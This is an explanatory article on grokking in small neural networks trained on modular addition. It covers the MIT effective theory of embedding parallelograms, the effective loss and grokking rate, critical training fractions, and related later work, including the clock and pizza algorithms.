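# The MIT effective theory of grokking and the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition

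## Delayed generalization and the modular addition task

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training examples, keeps failing on new examples for a long time, and then learns to answer those too, with no change to the data or the training procedure. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI named the pattern in *Grokking* and first demonstrated it, using small networks that had to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables.

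A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each step of training feeds it examples, computes a measure of error called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers want the network to generalize, meaning to give right answers on examples they kept out of training. A network with enough weights can instead memorize its training examples. The usual sign is that the loss keeps falling on those examples while it rises on the held-out ones, and engineers normally stop training at that point. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the OpenAI team continued by accident because the person training the network went on vacation and forgot to turn it off. By the time the team noticed, the network was getting held-out examples right. This delayed generalization is called grokking,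 after a word from the novelist Robert Heinlein, whose characters grok a thing when they understand it so well that they become part of it.

Power and colleagues opened their paper with a training run on division modulo 97, a task closely related to the addition task described below. They trained on a random half of the 9,312 entries in the full table. Accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely rose until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000.

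That run is deliberately extreme. To show how late generalization can begin, the team raised its usual limit of 100,000 steps to one million and switched off weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and tends to help networks generalize. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a less extreme case, a network trained on addition modulo 113 with weight decay on. It fitted its training data early, and its held-out accuracy climbed to nearly 100 percent after around 10,000 passes through that data.

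Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, measures the delay as the step at which held-out accuracy first passes some threshold, divided by the step at which training accuracy does. This ratio is roughly 1,000 for the division run, though the exact figure depends on the threshold. Accuracy also depends only on whether the top-ranked answer is right, so it can miss gradual improvement. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a network's probability for the right answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45 on every held-out example, but its accuracy stays at zero because some wrong answer is always slightly more probable. A flat stretch in the held-out accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence that nothing is happening inside the network.

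Grokking resembles double descent, an older finding in which held-out error falls, rises to a peak around the point where the network can only just fit its training data, and then falls again as the network grows or training continues. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) documented this in image and translation networks. In grokking, held-out accuracy improves long after the network has fit its training data, and stays near chance for most of the time in between. The two may still share a cause. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) argues that in both, patterns that generalize well but take long to learn eventually replace patterns that are quick to learn but generalize badly.

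### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition maps two numbers a and b to the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. Adding hours on a clock is modular addition with p = 12. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Inputs and answers run from 0 to p − 1 (a clock shows 12 instead of 0), and researchers usually pick a prime for p, such as 53, 59, 97 or 113.

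The network's input includes none of this. Each number is a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate how it relates to the others. Power and colleagues point out that renaming the symbols turns multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 into addition modulo 96, so the two tasks are equivalent for a network. Any order that a trained network imposes on its symbols must come from the entries of the table.

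Google PAIR, a group that publishes explainers on machine learning, calls modular addition "the fruit fly of grokking". The task is small enough for researchers to examine all of it. With p = 113, the table has 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30 percent of them and tested it on all of the remaining 8,900 or so, so their accuracy figures have no sampling error.

With a finite table, a researcher can also compute the best score any learner could reach from a given training set, and so check whether a network that failed could have succeeded. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, did this for a ten-by-ten addition table. If a whole row is missing from training, the other rows don't determine its answers, and the best possible score on the 30 test entries drops from 100 to 71 percent. With three rows missing, it is 14 percent. Ootani trained 144 networks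 with 12,000 to 50 million weights, and none scored significantly above the best possible score for its training set.

Researchers also know the rule in advance. Zhao gives a small example modulo 5, with a training set that contains 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table that stores these three facts gets a perfect score on them, and so does a network that has learned to add. On the unseen pair 2 + 4, the network gives 1, but the lookup table has no stored answer and can only guess. Modulo 97, blind guessing is right about 1 percent of the time, whereas a network that has learned to add scores close to 100 percent. Because the split is random, the test questions are of the same kind as the training questions, so a difference between them can't explain a failure.

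Modular addition is convenient to study because the task is tiny. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with what networks do today.

### From two symbols to an answer

The network first converts each input symbol into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the symbol. Embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them along with the other weights. A part of the network called the decoder then uses the embeddings of the two inputs to compute a score, called a logit, for each of the p candidate answers. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit.

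Power and colleagues used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 400,000 weights excluding the embeddings. The distinctive part of a transformer is attention, which lets the vector at one position in the input draw on the vectors at other positions, in proportions that the network computes from the vectors themselves. Because those proportions depend on the inputs, attention gives a network a mechanism for multiplying one input by another, which simpler decoders lack.

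Two training settings, weight decay and the training fraction, come up constantly. Power and colleagues compared many settings and found that adding weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. The training fraction is the share of all possible input pairs used for training, but papers count pairs differently, which affects comparisons between their figures. If a + b and b + a count as separate entries, a random 30 percent of the table includes about half of the unordered pairs in at least one order, rather than the 30 percent it would include if they counted as one entry.

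Vectors with 256 entries can't be plotted directly, so researchers project the embeddings onto their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first two components give the flat projection that keeps the most variation. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) plots this projection at different stages of training for a transformer learning addition modulo 53. The plot showed no structure while the network was only fitting its training set, but the 53 numbers lay on a circle when it reached perfect generalization.

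Such an arrangement is a circular embedding. The number a sits at the point

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)),

where k, the frequency, is a whole number that sets how far round the circle one travels from each number to the next. With p = 12 and k = 1 this is the ordinary clock face. With k = 5 each step covers 150 degrees, so 1 sits where a clock has its 5, and 2 sits where a clock has its 10. The order looks scrambled, but equal steps in the numbers are still equal turns round the circle, and addition needs nothing more. When p is prime, every k from 1 to p − 1 gives each number its own place.

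### Three puzzles

Liu and colleagues broke grokking into three puzzles, and most later work takes up at least one of them.

The training loss depends only on the training entries, so it does not explain why the network generalizes. With p = 113 and some 8,900 entries held out, there are about 113 to the power of 8,900 ways to complete the table. All of them fit the training data, but exactly one is addition. Liu and colleagues explain generalization by the structure of the embeddings. Once the embeddings have the right structure (parallelograms, in the case of ordinary addition), a decoder that is correct on the training pairs is also correct on held-out pairs.

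A smaller training set usually worsens a model's final accuracy. Power and colleagues found that over a range of training fractions, final accuracy stayed at 100 percent but the time to reach it rose sharply. On one task, combining permutations of five objects, each percentage point of data removed between 30 and 25 percent increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. Over all five points, the time grew five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training set generally fell, if anything, and stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Liu and colleagues describe the time to generalize as diverging, or growing without limit, as the training set shrinks towards a critical size. They identify this size as the least data that can determine a good set of embeddings.

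The delay needs its own explanation because it does not always happen. With larger training sets, Power and colleagues saw training and held-out accuracy rise more or less together. Liu and colleagues regard grokking as a fixable result of poorly tuned training settings. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) gave that view some support from outside modular arithmetic in *To Grok Grokking*, where they proved that grokking occurs in a form of linear regression and that the choice of training settings can lengthen or remove the delay.

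Researchers have found it harder to agree on which settings matter. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularization, which includes weight decay and other pressures towards simpler solutions. Yet the million-step division run grokked without weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob's *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (October 2026) still started from the question of what determines the delay between fitting and generalizing.

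### Effective theory and the MIT papers

*Towards Understanding Grokking*, by Ziming Liu, Ouail Kitouni, Niklas Nolte, Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and Mike Williams, came from the physics department at MIT. Its main tool was an effective theory, a simplified model that keeps only the variables needed to predict the behaviour of interest. Physicists use such theories all the time. For example, the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas works without tracking individual molecules.

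Liu and colleagues modeled only the embeddings and left out the decoder. They replaced the real loss, which depends on every weight in the network, with an effective loss that depends only on the embeddings' positions relative to one another, as if the embeddings were particles exerting forces on each other. In this analogy, the decoder is the environment, and its forces on the particles do little harm when weak but spoil the structure when strong. The resulting model is simple enough to predict how much data and time a network needs. It loses some accuracy because a real decoder learns at the same time as the embeddings, and Liu and colleagues suspect that leaving it out explains part of the numerical gap between their theory and their experiments.

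A more serious restriction is that using the theory requires knowing what a good arrangement of embeddings looks like, and nobody knows that for photographs or film reviews. Later in 2022, three of the six researchers tried a more general approach in *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). They summarized the whole network with one number, the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and attributed the delay to the norm's slow decline from too large a starting value. Guided by this idea, they produced grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though it was weaker than on arithmetic.

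That left open what a trained decoder does with a circle of numbers. Nanda and colleagues took their own trained transformer apart and found that it adds two numbers by adding their angles, a procedure now known as the clock algorithm. Liu and Tegmark then worked with Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas, also at MIT, to see whether other networks do the same. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks of quite similar design often use another method, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two embeddings and reads the answer from the direction of the midpoint. A hint of the idea had appeared in the 2022 paper, where Liu and colleagues plotted a decoder's answers across the plane of a circular embedding and called a region that shares one answer a "pizza slice".

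## How structured embeddings let a network generalize

To work out why a network gets unseen sums right, Liu and colleagues built a toy model simple enough to reason about on paper. Its task is ordinary addition, so 8 + 6 is 14 and nothing wraps around. Each number i from 0 to p − 1 has a trainable embedding E_i. The model adds the two input embeddings and passes the total to the decoder, which must produce the label of the answer:

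(i, j) → Dec(E_i + E_j).

In one version of the task, each answer c is labeled with a fixed random vector Y_c, which the decoder has to reproduce. In another, the decoder picks c from a list of candidates. The labels contain no information about arithmetic in either version. In the first, for example, Y_14 is on average no closer to Y_13 than to Y_2. Since i + j and j + i give the same total, they count as one example. With p = 10, there are 55 examples, and the answers range from 0 to 18.

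The decoder receives only the sum of the two embeddings. If two pairs of embeddings have the same sum, the model gives both pairs the same answer, whatever function the decoder computes.

### Parallelograms

Four numbers (i, j, m, n) form a parallelogram when

E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n.

Rearranging gives E_i − E_m = E_n − E_j. The step from m to i equals the step from j to n, so the four points are the corners of a parallelogram, with i and j at opposite corners. If the embeddings lie on a line, the parallelogram collapses onto that line. Trained embeddings never satisfy the equation exactly, so in practice E_i + E_j and E_m + E_n only have to agree within a small tolerance.

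Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9, and the decoder has learned that Dec(E_6 + E_8) = Y_14. If (5, 9, 6, 8) is a parallelogram, then E_5 + E_9 is the same vector as E_6 + E_8, so the decoder also maps it to Y_14. The network therefore answers 5 + 9 correctly without having trained on it.

Correct addition allows a parallelogram only where i + j = m + n. The representation quality index, or RQI, is the share of allowed parallelograms that the embeddings contain. For p = 4, three are allowed, from 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. If 0, 1, 2 and 3 sit at positions 0, 1, 2 and 5 on a line, only the first holds, and the RQI is 1/3. Moving 3 from position 5 to position 3 makes all three hold and raises the RQI to 1. Any evenly spaced line, E_k = a + kb, has an RQI of 1, and random embeddings almost always have an RQI of 0.

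Liu and colleagues show two trained networks with p = 11 and two-dimensional embeddings, both with perfect training accuracy. The network with an RQI of 0.0 gets 10 percent of held-out pairs right, and the one with an RQI of 0.6 gets 90 percent right. Accuracy can exceed the RQI because a held-out pair needs only one parallelogram linking it to a training pair, and often several possible parallelograms could provide that link.

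### Two propositions

A parallelogram can also produce mistakes. If E_5 + E_9 equaled E_6 + E_7, the network would answer 13 to both, although 5 + 9 is 14. Liu and colleagues' first proposition is that when the training loss is zero, every parallelogram joins pairs with equal sums. If E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n, the decoder receives the same input for both pairs, so it gives the same output. Zero loss requires that output to equal the labels of both i + j and m + n. Different sums have different label vectors, so i + j must equal m + n.

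The proof relies on zero loss for both pairs, so it covers only parallelograms between training pairs, although the proposition is worded more broadly. It does not rule out a false parallelogram between a training pair and a held-out pair.

The second proposition adds the assumption that the decoder is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Training pairs with equal sums must then form parallelograms. If two training pairs satisfy i + j = m + n, zero loss means that the decoder gives both the same label. An injective decoder can do that only if its two inputs are the same, so E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n.

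These parallelograms join pairs that the network already answers correctly. Generalization comes from combining them. In an example with p = 6, Liu and colleagues start from four training pairs:

- 0 + 4 = 1 + 3, which gives E_3 − E_0 = E_4 − E_1.
- 1 + 5 = 2 + 4, which gives E_4 − E_1 = E_5 − E_2.

Together these give E_3 − E_0 = E_5 − E_2, or E_0 + E_5 = E_2 + E_3. The four embeddings therefore form a parallelogram, even though neither 0 + 5 nor 2 + 3 is in the training set. If we add 0 + 5 to the training set, the network can answer 2 + 3 as well.

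Three more pairs determine the whole arrangement. Since 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, the number 1 must sit midway between 0 and 2, and since 2 + 4 = 3 + 3, the number 3 must sit midway between 2 and 4. All six numbers must then lie at equal steps along a line. Seven of the 21 possible pairs are enough to determine this arrangement (Liu and colleagues count eight, but their list includes 2 + 4 twice).

### Predicting accuracy from the embeddings

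This argument lets us predict a network's accuracy without running its decoder. Liu and colleagues counted the training pairs and every other pair that forms an allowed parallelogram with one of them, then divided the total by the number of pairs in the full table. This prediction agreed well with the measured accuracy of networks trained on different fractions of the table, with p = 10 and one-dimensional embeddings.

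Part of that agreement is automatic, because both figures include the training pairs. A network that has only memorized 60 percent of the table scores 60 percent on each, so only accuracy above the training fraction is informative.

Liu and colleagues did not expect the agreement to hold in higher dimensions. The RQI depends on every coordinate of the embeddings. If the embeddings form a perfect line in the first coordinate but are random in many others, hardly any totals match and the RQI is close to 0. A decoder that ignores the random coordinates can still generalize perfectly.

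The prediction also fell short on a harder task, combining the six permutations of three objects, where the order of combination matters. Liu and colleagues represented each permutation by a matrix and multiplied the matrices instead of adding vectors. Measured accuracy matched or exceeded predicted accuracy, so they concluded that these networks must have some way of generalizing that the RQI does not capture.

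### How much the assumptions matter

The toy model adds the embeddings by design, so the network doesn't have to learn to add them. Liu and colleagues defend this design with a theorem that any function of two inputs whose order doesn't matter can be written as a function of the sum of their embeddings. For example, multiplication of positive numbers is exp(ln x + ln y), where the logarithm is the embedding and the exponential is the decoder. Summing therefore doesn't restrict the model to addition. But the theorem only guarantees that suitable embeddings and a suitable decoder exist, not that training will produce them or that a network free to combine its inputs in other ways would learn to sum their embeddings.

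Injectivity is a much stronger assumption, because it rules out memorization. A network that memorizes 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 separately sends two different totals to the same label, which an injective decoder cannot do. The network above with perfect training accuracy and an RQI of 0.0 memorized in this way. So the second proposition describes the embeddings of a network that isn't memorizing, but it doesn't explain why a network that has memorized its training set would later stop memorizing.

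Real decoders are often far from injective. Liu and colleagues trained networks with p = 4 on six pairs that would force all three parallelograms if the decoder were injective. Depending on the random initialization and the training settings, the networks formed every possible combination of the three. They formed more parallelograms when the decoder learned slowly relative to the embeddings.

Good geometry also doesn't help with an answer that never occurs in training. The seven pairs in the p = 6 example force the embeddings onto a perfect line, but their only sums are 2, 4 and 6. Of the 14 held-out pairs, the network can answer only 2 + 2. The correct labels for the other 13 never appeared in training, and because labels are arbitrary, the decoder can't infer them from the ones it has learned.

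This matters at the sizes that Liu and colleagues used. With p = 10, the answers 0, 1, 17 and 18 each come from a single pair, so holding out that pair removes its answer from the training set. If a random 40 percent of the pairs are used for training, on average about a third of the held-out pairs have a sum that no training pair shares. Even with 45 of the 55 pairs in training, about a tenth of the held-out pairs do. The predicted accuracy accounts for these missing sums because it requires a link to a training pair, but the RQI does not account for them. Modular addition largely avoids the problem. Modulo 53, every answer comes from 27 pairs, so a training set of any useful size will almost certainly include every answer.

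### A transformer on addition modulo 53

The toy model has addition built in, but the transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on addition modulo 53 had to learn how to combine two numbers' embeddings, each with 256 entries. After 1,000 steps, its training accuracy was 100 percent and its held-out accuracy was 10 percent. By 20,000 steps, both were 100 percent, and the circle described earlier had appeared in the embeddings.

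The circle supports the general idea that structure and generalization appear together, but it does not confirm the parallelogram condition, because on a circle the embeddings of two pairs with the same answer usually add up to different totals. The lack of visible structure at 1,000 steps is also weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and colleagues tried a second method of flattening the embeddings and again found no structure, but they acknowledge that no such method is guaranteed to reveal existing structure.

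They also measured how widely the embeddings spread across directions. If s_i is the fraction of the variance along the i-th principal component, the entropy is

S = −Σ s_i log s_i,

and e^S acts as an effective number of dimensions. Variance spread evenly over ten directions gives 10, and a single perfect circle gives 2. Over 100 random starts, this number rose until the network generalized and then dropped sharply. Liu and colleagues read the drop as the discovery of a low-dimensional structure, after which the decoder ignores most of the remaining directions.

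The plotted values stay between about 30 and 55, however, so even after the drop the embeddings contained much more than a circle. When Liu and colleagues kept only the first few principal components of the final embeddings, the network still reached 99 percent accuracy, which supports the claim that the decoder ignores the rest.

Later measurements also show the fall, but with different timing. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that a normalized entropy fell throughout training, with no initial rise, and crossed a threshold of about 0.61 before held-out accuracy improved. The rise that Liu and colleagues saw may be specific to their setup. The order matters because a fall that comes before generalization could be a cause of it, while one that comes afterwards seems more likely to be the network simplifying a solution it has already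 found.

Some of the final structure seems to be present before training starts. When Liu and colleagues projected the random initial embeddings onto the principal components of the final ones, they could already recognize much of the final arrangement. They compare this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network already contains a small part, the "winning ticket", that can learn the task well by itself. In their version, the winning ticket is a set of directions in the embedding space.

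That is less of a coincidence than it sounds. Fifty-three random vectors with 256 entries each are almost certain to be linearly independent, and a linear map can then send them to any arrangement in the plane, including a circle. Some view of the initial embeddings was bound to look right, but how training settled on that view still needs explaining. Other researchers have found structure that appears after initialization but before the network generalizes. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) argues that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there, since much of the algorithm's structure forms even when wrong training labels prevent generalization.

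### Changing the embeddings directly

These results show that structure and generalization appear together, but not whether one causes the other. Several groups have since tested this by interfering with the embeddings. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that freezing the embedding layer at its random starting values kept the embeddings unstructured and suppressed grokking.

In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) supplied the structure in advance. They trained a network on a quarter of the addition table modulo 113 and varied only how they encoded the numbers. When each number was an arbitrary separate symbol, the network grokked. Generalization was also delayed when they used embeddings from an OpenAI language model, which contain general information about numbers. But when they encoded each number by its position on several circles, the network fitted the training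 data and generalized at the same time.

That experiment requires knowing the right structure beforehand. Xu and colleagues got around this by training a small network first and copying its embeddings into a larger one. An eight-layer transformer initialized with these embeddings generalized with little delay, and training both networks took about a fifth as long as training the transformer from scratch. The small network still goes through the delay, but this takes far less compute. The copied embeddings helped only to the extent that the small network had itself begun to generalize, so the benefit came from their structure.

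Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, showed that a transformer can learn modular addition even when every internal layer stays frozen at its random starting values. They trained only the input embeddings and the output layer, which holds one vector per candidate answer. On addition modulo 199, the network reached 100 percent held-out accuracy, and its embeddings formed circles. When they trained only the output layer, the network fitted 47.9 percent of its training examples and got 0.4 percent of held-out ones right, no better than guessing. Training only the input embeddings gave 1.2 percent held-out accuracy, so trained input embeddings were necessary here but not sufficient.

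It is less clear that a trainable embedding layer causes the delay. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found that simple networks without one could generalize immediately on modular arithmetic, and that adding one introduced the delay. But in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Andrey Gromov demonstrated grokking in a two-layer network with no trainable encoder, and presented this as a limit on Liu and colleagues' account of competition between embeddings and decoder. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an embedding. If each number enters the network as a separate symbol, the first layer's weights include a trainable vector for that number, which acts as an embedding. The weights in Gromov's network became periodic, much as the transformer's embeddings became circular.

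*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) found orderly embeddings in networks that had generalized on a range of tasks. It also raised a different objection to the 2022 work, that the geometry describes what a generalizing network looks like but doesn't explain why training produces it.

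## The effective loss and the minimum amount of training data

Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation for why training should produce parallelograms. In their effective theory, when two training pairs have the same answer, a force pulls the sums of their embeddings together. The force disappears only when the two sums are equal and the embeddings form a parallelogram. The theory leaves out the decoder, but it still predicts how much of the addition table a network needs and how long the embeddings take to become ordered.

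### A loss without a decoder

A training set supplies a list of conditions. Each has the form E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n, for two different training pairs with i + j = m + n. With N conditions, the effective loss is

ℓ_eff = ℓ₀ / Z₀,

ℓ₀ = (1/N) Σ |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²,

Z₀ = Σ |E_k|².

So ℓ₀ is the average squared violation of the conditions, and Z₀ is the total squared length of the embeddings. Each embedding moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

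dE_i/dt = −∂ℓ_eff/∂E_i.

This is a gradient flow, the limit of ordinary training as the steps become very small. Liu and colleagues apply it to embeddings normalized by subtracting their average and dividing by their overall spread, so the theory describes the shape of the arrangement but not its position or size.

The effective loss divides ℓ₀ by Z₀ because shrinking all the embeddings to zero would otherwise be the easiest way to satisfy every condition. Halving every embedding divides both ℓ₀ and Z₀ by four, so ℓ_eff doesn't change. Because ℓ_eff doesn't depend on the embeddings' overall scale, the flow keeps Z₀ constant. It also keeps the sum of the embeddings, C = Σ E_k, constant, because the changes caused by each condition cancel in the sum. Together, these two conserved quantities prevent the embeddings from collapsing to a point. If the embeddings sum to zero, they can only coincide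 at zero, which would make Z₀ zero too.

The published proof that C is constant omits the term 2ℓ₀C/Z₀², which comes from differentiating Z₀. This term vanishes when C is zero, so C stays constant for centred embeddings but not in general.

Liu and colleagues motivate the loss with a linear decoder, Dec(x) = Ax + b. Suppose two training pairs have embedding sums x and x′ and the same label y. If each sum can move freely to reduce its squared error, it moves at the rate

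dx/dt = −ηAᵀ(Ax + b − y),

where η is the learning rate of the embeddings. Subtracting the same equation for x′ removes both the label and b:

d(x − x′)/dt = −ηAᵀA(x − x′).

The gap between the two sums, x and x′, closes as if a spring joined them. If the decoder learns so slowly that A keeps its random starting value, AᵀA is close to the identity matrix for standard starting weights. The spring's energy is then half the squared distance between x and x′, and averaging over all the conditions gives ℓ₀ up to a constant factor. Liu and colleagues then divide by Z₀ to make the result independent of scale. The derivation assumes a linear decoder that barely learns.

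These springs only attract, and nothing in the loss pushes apart sums with different answers. In *Neural Embeddings Evolve as Interacting Particles*, Mehta, Liu and Tegmark estimated the force from trained addition networks by fitting a second network to the motion of the embeddings. They found a locally quadratic attraction, like that of the springs, but also a repulsion that the effective loss lacks.

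### When the conditions force a line

The conditions are linear equations, and every coordinate of the embeddings satisfies the same ones, so it is enough to study embeddings with a single coordinate. These embeddings have p unknown positions. An evenly spaced line still satisfies every condition after it is shifted or stretched, so at least two degrees of freedom always remain, the a and b in E_k = a + kb.

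If exactly two remain, evenly spaced lines are the only arrangements with zero loss, and the flow leads to one of them. If three or more remain, other arrangements also have zero loss, and a random start will almost always end in one of those, leaving some of the parallelograms unformed.

The same equations give the time needed. Liu and colleagues collect the positions in a list R and write the flow as

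dR/dt = −HR,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ₀, divided by Z₀. This leaves out the term that keeps Z₀ constant, but that term only rescales all the positions together, so the shape evolves in the same way. Each eigenvector of H is a pattern of positions that keeps its form while it shrinks, and its eigenvalue λ is the rate of shrinking:

R(t) = Σ a_i v_i exp(−λ_i t).

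In increasing order, the first two eigenvalues are always zero and correspond to shifting and stretching the embeddings. All the other patterns are departures from an evenly spaced line. The slowest of these shrinks at the rate λ₃, so it falls by a factor of e in time 1/λ₃, or 1/(λ₃η) training steps. Liu and colleagues call λ₃ the grokking rate. The embeddings settle into an evenly spaced line only if λ₃ is positive, because a value of zero leaves a third degree of freedom. The larger λ₃ is, the sooner they settle.

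### The case of four numbers

With p = 4 there are ten pairs and three possible conditions:

- E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, which needs the training pairs 0 + 2 and 1 + 1.
- E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2, which needs 0 + 3 and 1 + 2.
- E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2, which needs 1 + 3 and 2 + 2.

Adding the first condition to the third gives the second, so any two imply the remaining one. Four positions with two independent conditions have two degrees of freedom, the same number as evenly spaced points on a line. With only the first condition, the positions have three degrees of freedom. The earlier example, with positions 0, 1, 2 and 5, satisfies that condition, so the loss is already zero and no force moves the last number from 5 to 3.

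We can find λ₃ from the coefficients of each condition with all its terms on the left side: (1, −2, 1, 0), (1, −1, −1, 1) and (0, 1, −2, 1). If Z₀ = 1, the nonzero eigenvalues of H are 2/N times the nonzero eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between these lists. For the first two conditions, the matrix has rows (6, 2) and (2, 4), with eigenvalues 5 − √5 and 5 + √5. Since N = 2, the multiplier is 1, and λ₃ is 5 − √5, or about 2.76. For all three conditions, the eigenvalues are 0, 6 and 10, and the multiplier is 2/3, so λ₃ is 4.

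| Conditions in the training set | Training pairs they need | λ₃ | Time 1/λ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2 | 0 | never |
| First and third | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| First and second | 4 | 2.76 | 0.36 |
| All three | 6 | 4 | 0.25 |

The last condition adds no new constraint, but it still speeds up the straightening, so more data helps even after the line is fully determined. The two middle rows show that training sets of the same size can lead to different speeds, which is why Liu and colleagues treat λ₃ as a random quantity that depends on which pairs the training set includes.

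Whether a training set determines a line depends on which pairs it contains as well as how many. Of the 210 ways to choose four pairs from ten, only three determine a line. Seven pairs chosen at random determine one 43 percent of the time, eight pairs 73 percent of the time, and nine pairs always.

### Comparison with trained networks

For p = 10, Liu and colleagues computed how often a random training set leaves exactly two degrees of freedom. This frequency rises sharply around a training fraction of 0.4, or 22 of the 55 pairs.

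A rough count explains this number. If three training pairs share an answer, two conditions make their sums equal, and in general each answer contributes one fewer independent condition than it has training pairs. A training set of m pairs with d different answers therefore gives at most m − d independent conditions, and a line requires p − 2, which is eight here. A random set of 22 pairs contains about 13.7 different answers on average, which leaves at most about 8.3 conditions. A random set of 17 pairs leaves only about 5.2.

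So a random training set supplies enough conditions to determine a line at a training fraction of roughly 0.4, but a carefully chosen set needs far less data. The ten pairs that add up to 8 or 9 make up only 18 percent of the table, and they force all the steps between neighbouring numbers to be equal.

To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of the table and counted the steps until the RQI passed 0.95, stopping at 10,000. The step counts also showed a transition at 0.4, and above it they fell as the training set grew. This is good evidence for the theory in the setting it was built for. However, the test measured the embeddings rather than held-out accuracy, which also depends on whether each answer occurs in training.

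The predicted times are less exact, and measured times followed the predicted trend without matching it closely. With the whole table and Z₀ = 1, λ₃ is 6/7, so at the learning rate of 0.001 that Liu and colleagues used, the slowest departure from a line should shrink by a factor of e in about 1,170 steps. (Their published plot seems to use values of λ₃ half as large, but it also uses 1/(2λ₃η) as the predicted time, so the predictions are the same.) When λ₃ is below 0.1, the predicted time is longer than the experiment's limit of 10,000 steps, so the experiment can't distinguish networks that would straighten slowly from those that never would.

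Liu and colleagues also compared the paths of the ten embeddings in theory and in a trained network over 2,000 steps. In both, the embeddings started disordered and became evenly spaced and in order after about 3/(λ₃η) steps, when the slowest-shrinking departure from even spacing should have fallen to 5 percent of its initial size. The paths agreed only qualitatively, which they again attributed to the theory leaving out the decoder.

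The decoder affects more than timing, since trained networks often form fewer parallelograms than their training data imply. Liu and colleagues assume that the implied parallelograms are an upper limit, and call this the Alexander Principle. They admit that the argument isn't rigorous and that a lucky initialization could violate the principle.

Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, showed how a learning decoder can leave parallelograms unformed. They studied two embeddings that should end up at the same point, again with a linear decoder. Let c be the gap between them, relative to its starting value, and let a be the decoder's sensitivity to that gap. Then

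da/dt = −2η_A c²a, dc/dt = −η_x a²c,

where η_A and η_x are the learning rates of the decoder and the embeddings. Training can lower the error by closing the gap or by making the decoder ignore it. The quantity

a²/(2η_A) − c²/η_x

stays constant throughout, and its sign decides the outcome. If it is positive, the embeddings meet. If it is negative, the decoder stops responding to the gap first, the force disappears, and the embeddings stay apart. The 2022 theory corresponds to η_A close to zero, where the first term is enormous and the embeddings always meet.

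### Is the critical fraction a property of the data?

In the effective theory, λ₃ depends only on which pairs are in the training set, not on the network's type or size. *Grokking modular arithmetic* says the theory predicts how much data a network needs to grok relatively fast, and Liu and colleagues say 0.4 is also consistent with the experiments of Power and colleagues.

That second agreement means little, because the threshold depends on p. By the count above, a training set needs no more than about 3p − 3 pairs, even if every answer occurs in it. For p = 10 that is 27 of 55 pairs, but for p = 97 it is 288 of 4,753, or 6 percent. A random training set would need somewhat more, since some of its conditions follow from others. Still, for ordinary addition the critical fraction falls towards zero as the table grows.

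Networks trained on modular addition need much more than 6 percent, and the reported figures vary. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that transformers grokked modular addition and subtraction with 35 percent of the data but not with 25 percent or less. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports grokking with 20 percent of the table modulo 97, and generalization without the delay at larger fractions. That 20 percent counts a + b and b + a separately, so it covers about 36 percent of the unordered pairs. The closeness of this figure to 0.4 is a coincidence, because the theory's threshold depends strongly on p.

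The network matters as well. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) varied the width of networks learning modular addition and found that wider ones reached near-perfect held-out accuracy with less data. An account based only on the training pairs can't explain that. (The weight-norm explanation gives a different reading of the critical size.)

Baek and colleagues separated the two influences. They trained networks to decide whether a relation holds between two of 30 items, for example whether two numbers leave the same remainder after division by 3. Specifying which of three groups each number belongs to takes 30 log₂ 3, or about 48 bits. A yes-or-no example supplies at most one bit, so a learner needs at least 48 of the 900 entries. Random examples often repeat information, however. If each one reveals one of the b bits at random, the number needed to recover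 a share s of them is

m = log(1 − s) / log(1 − 1/b).

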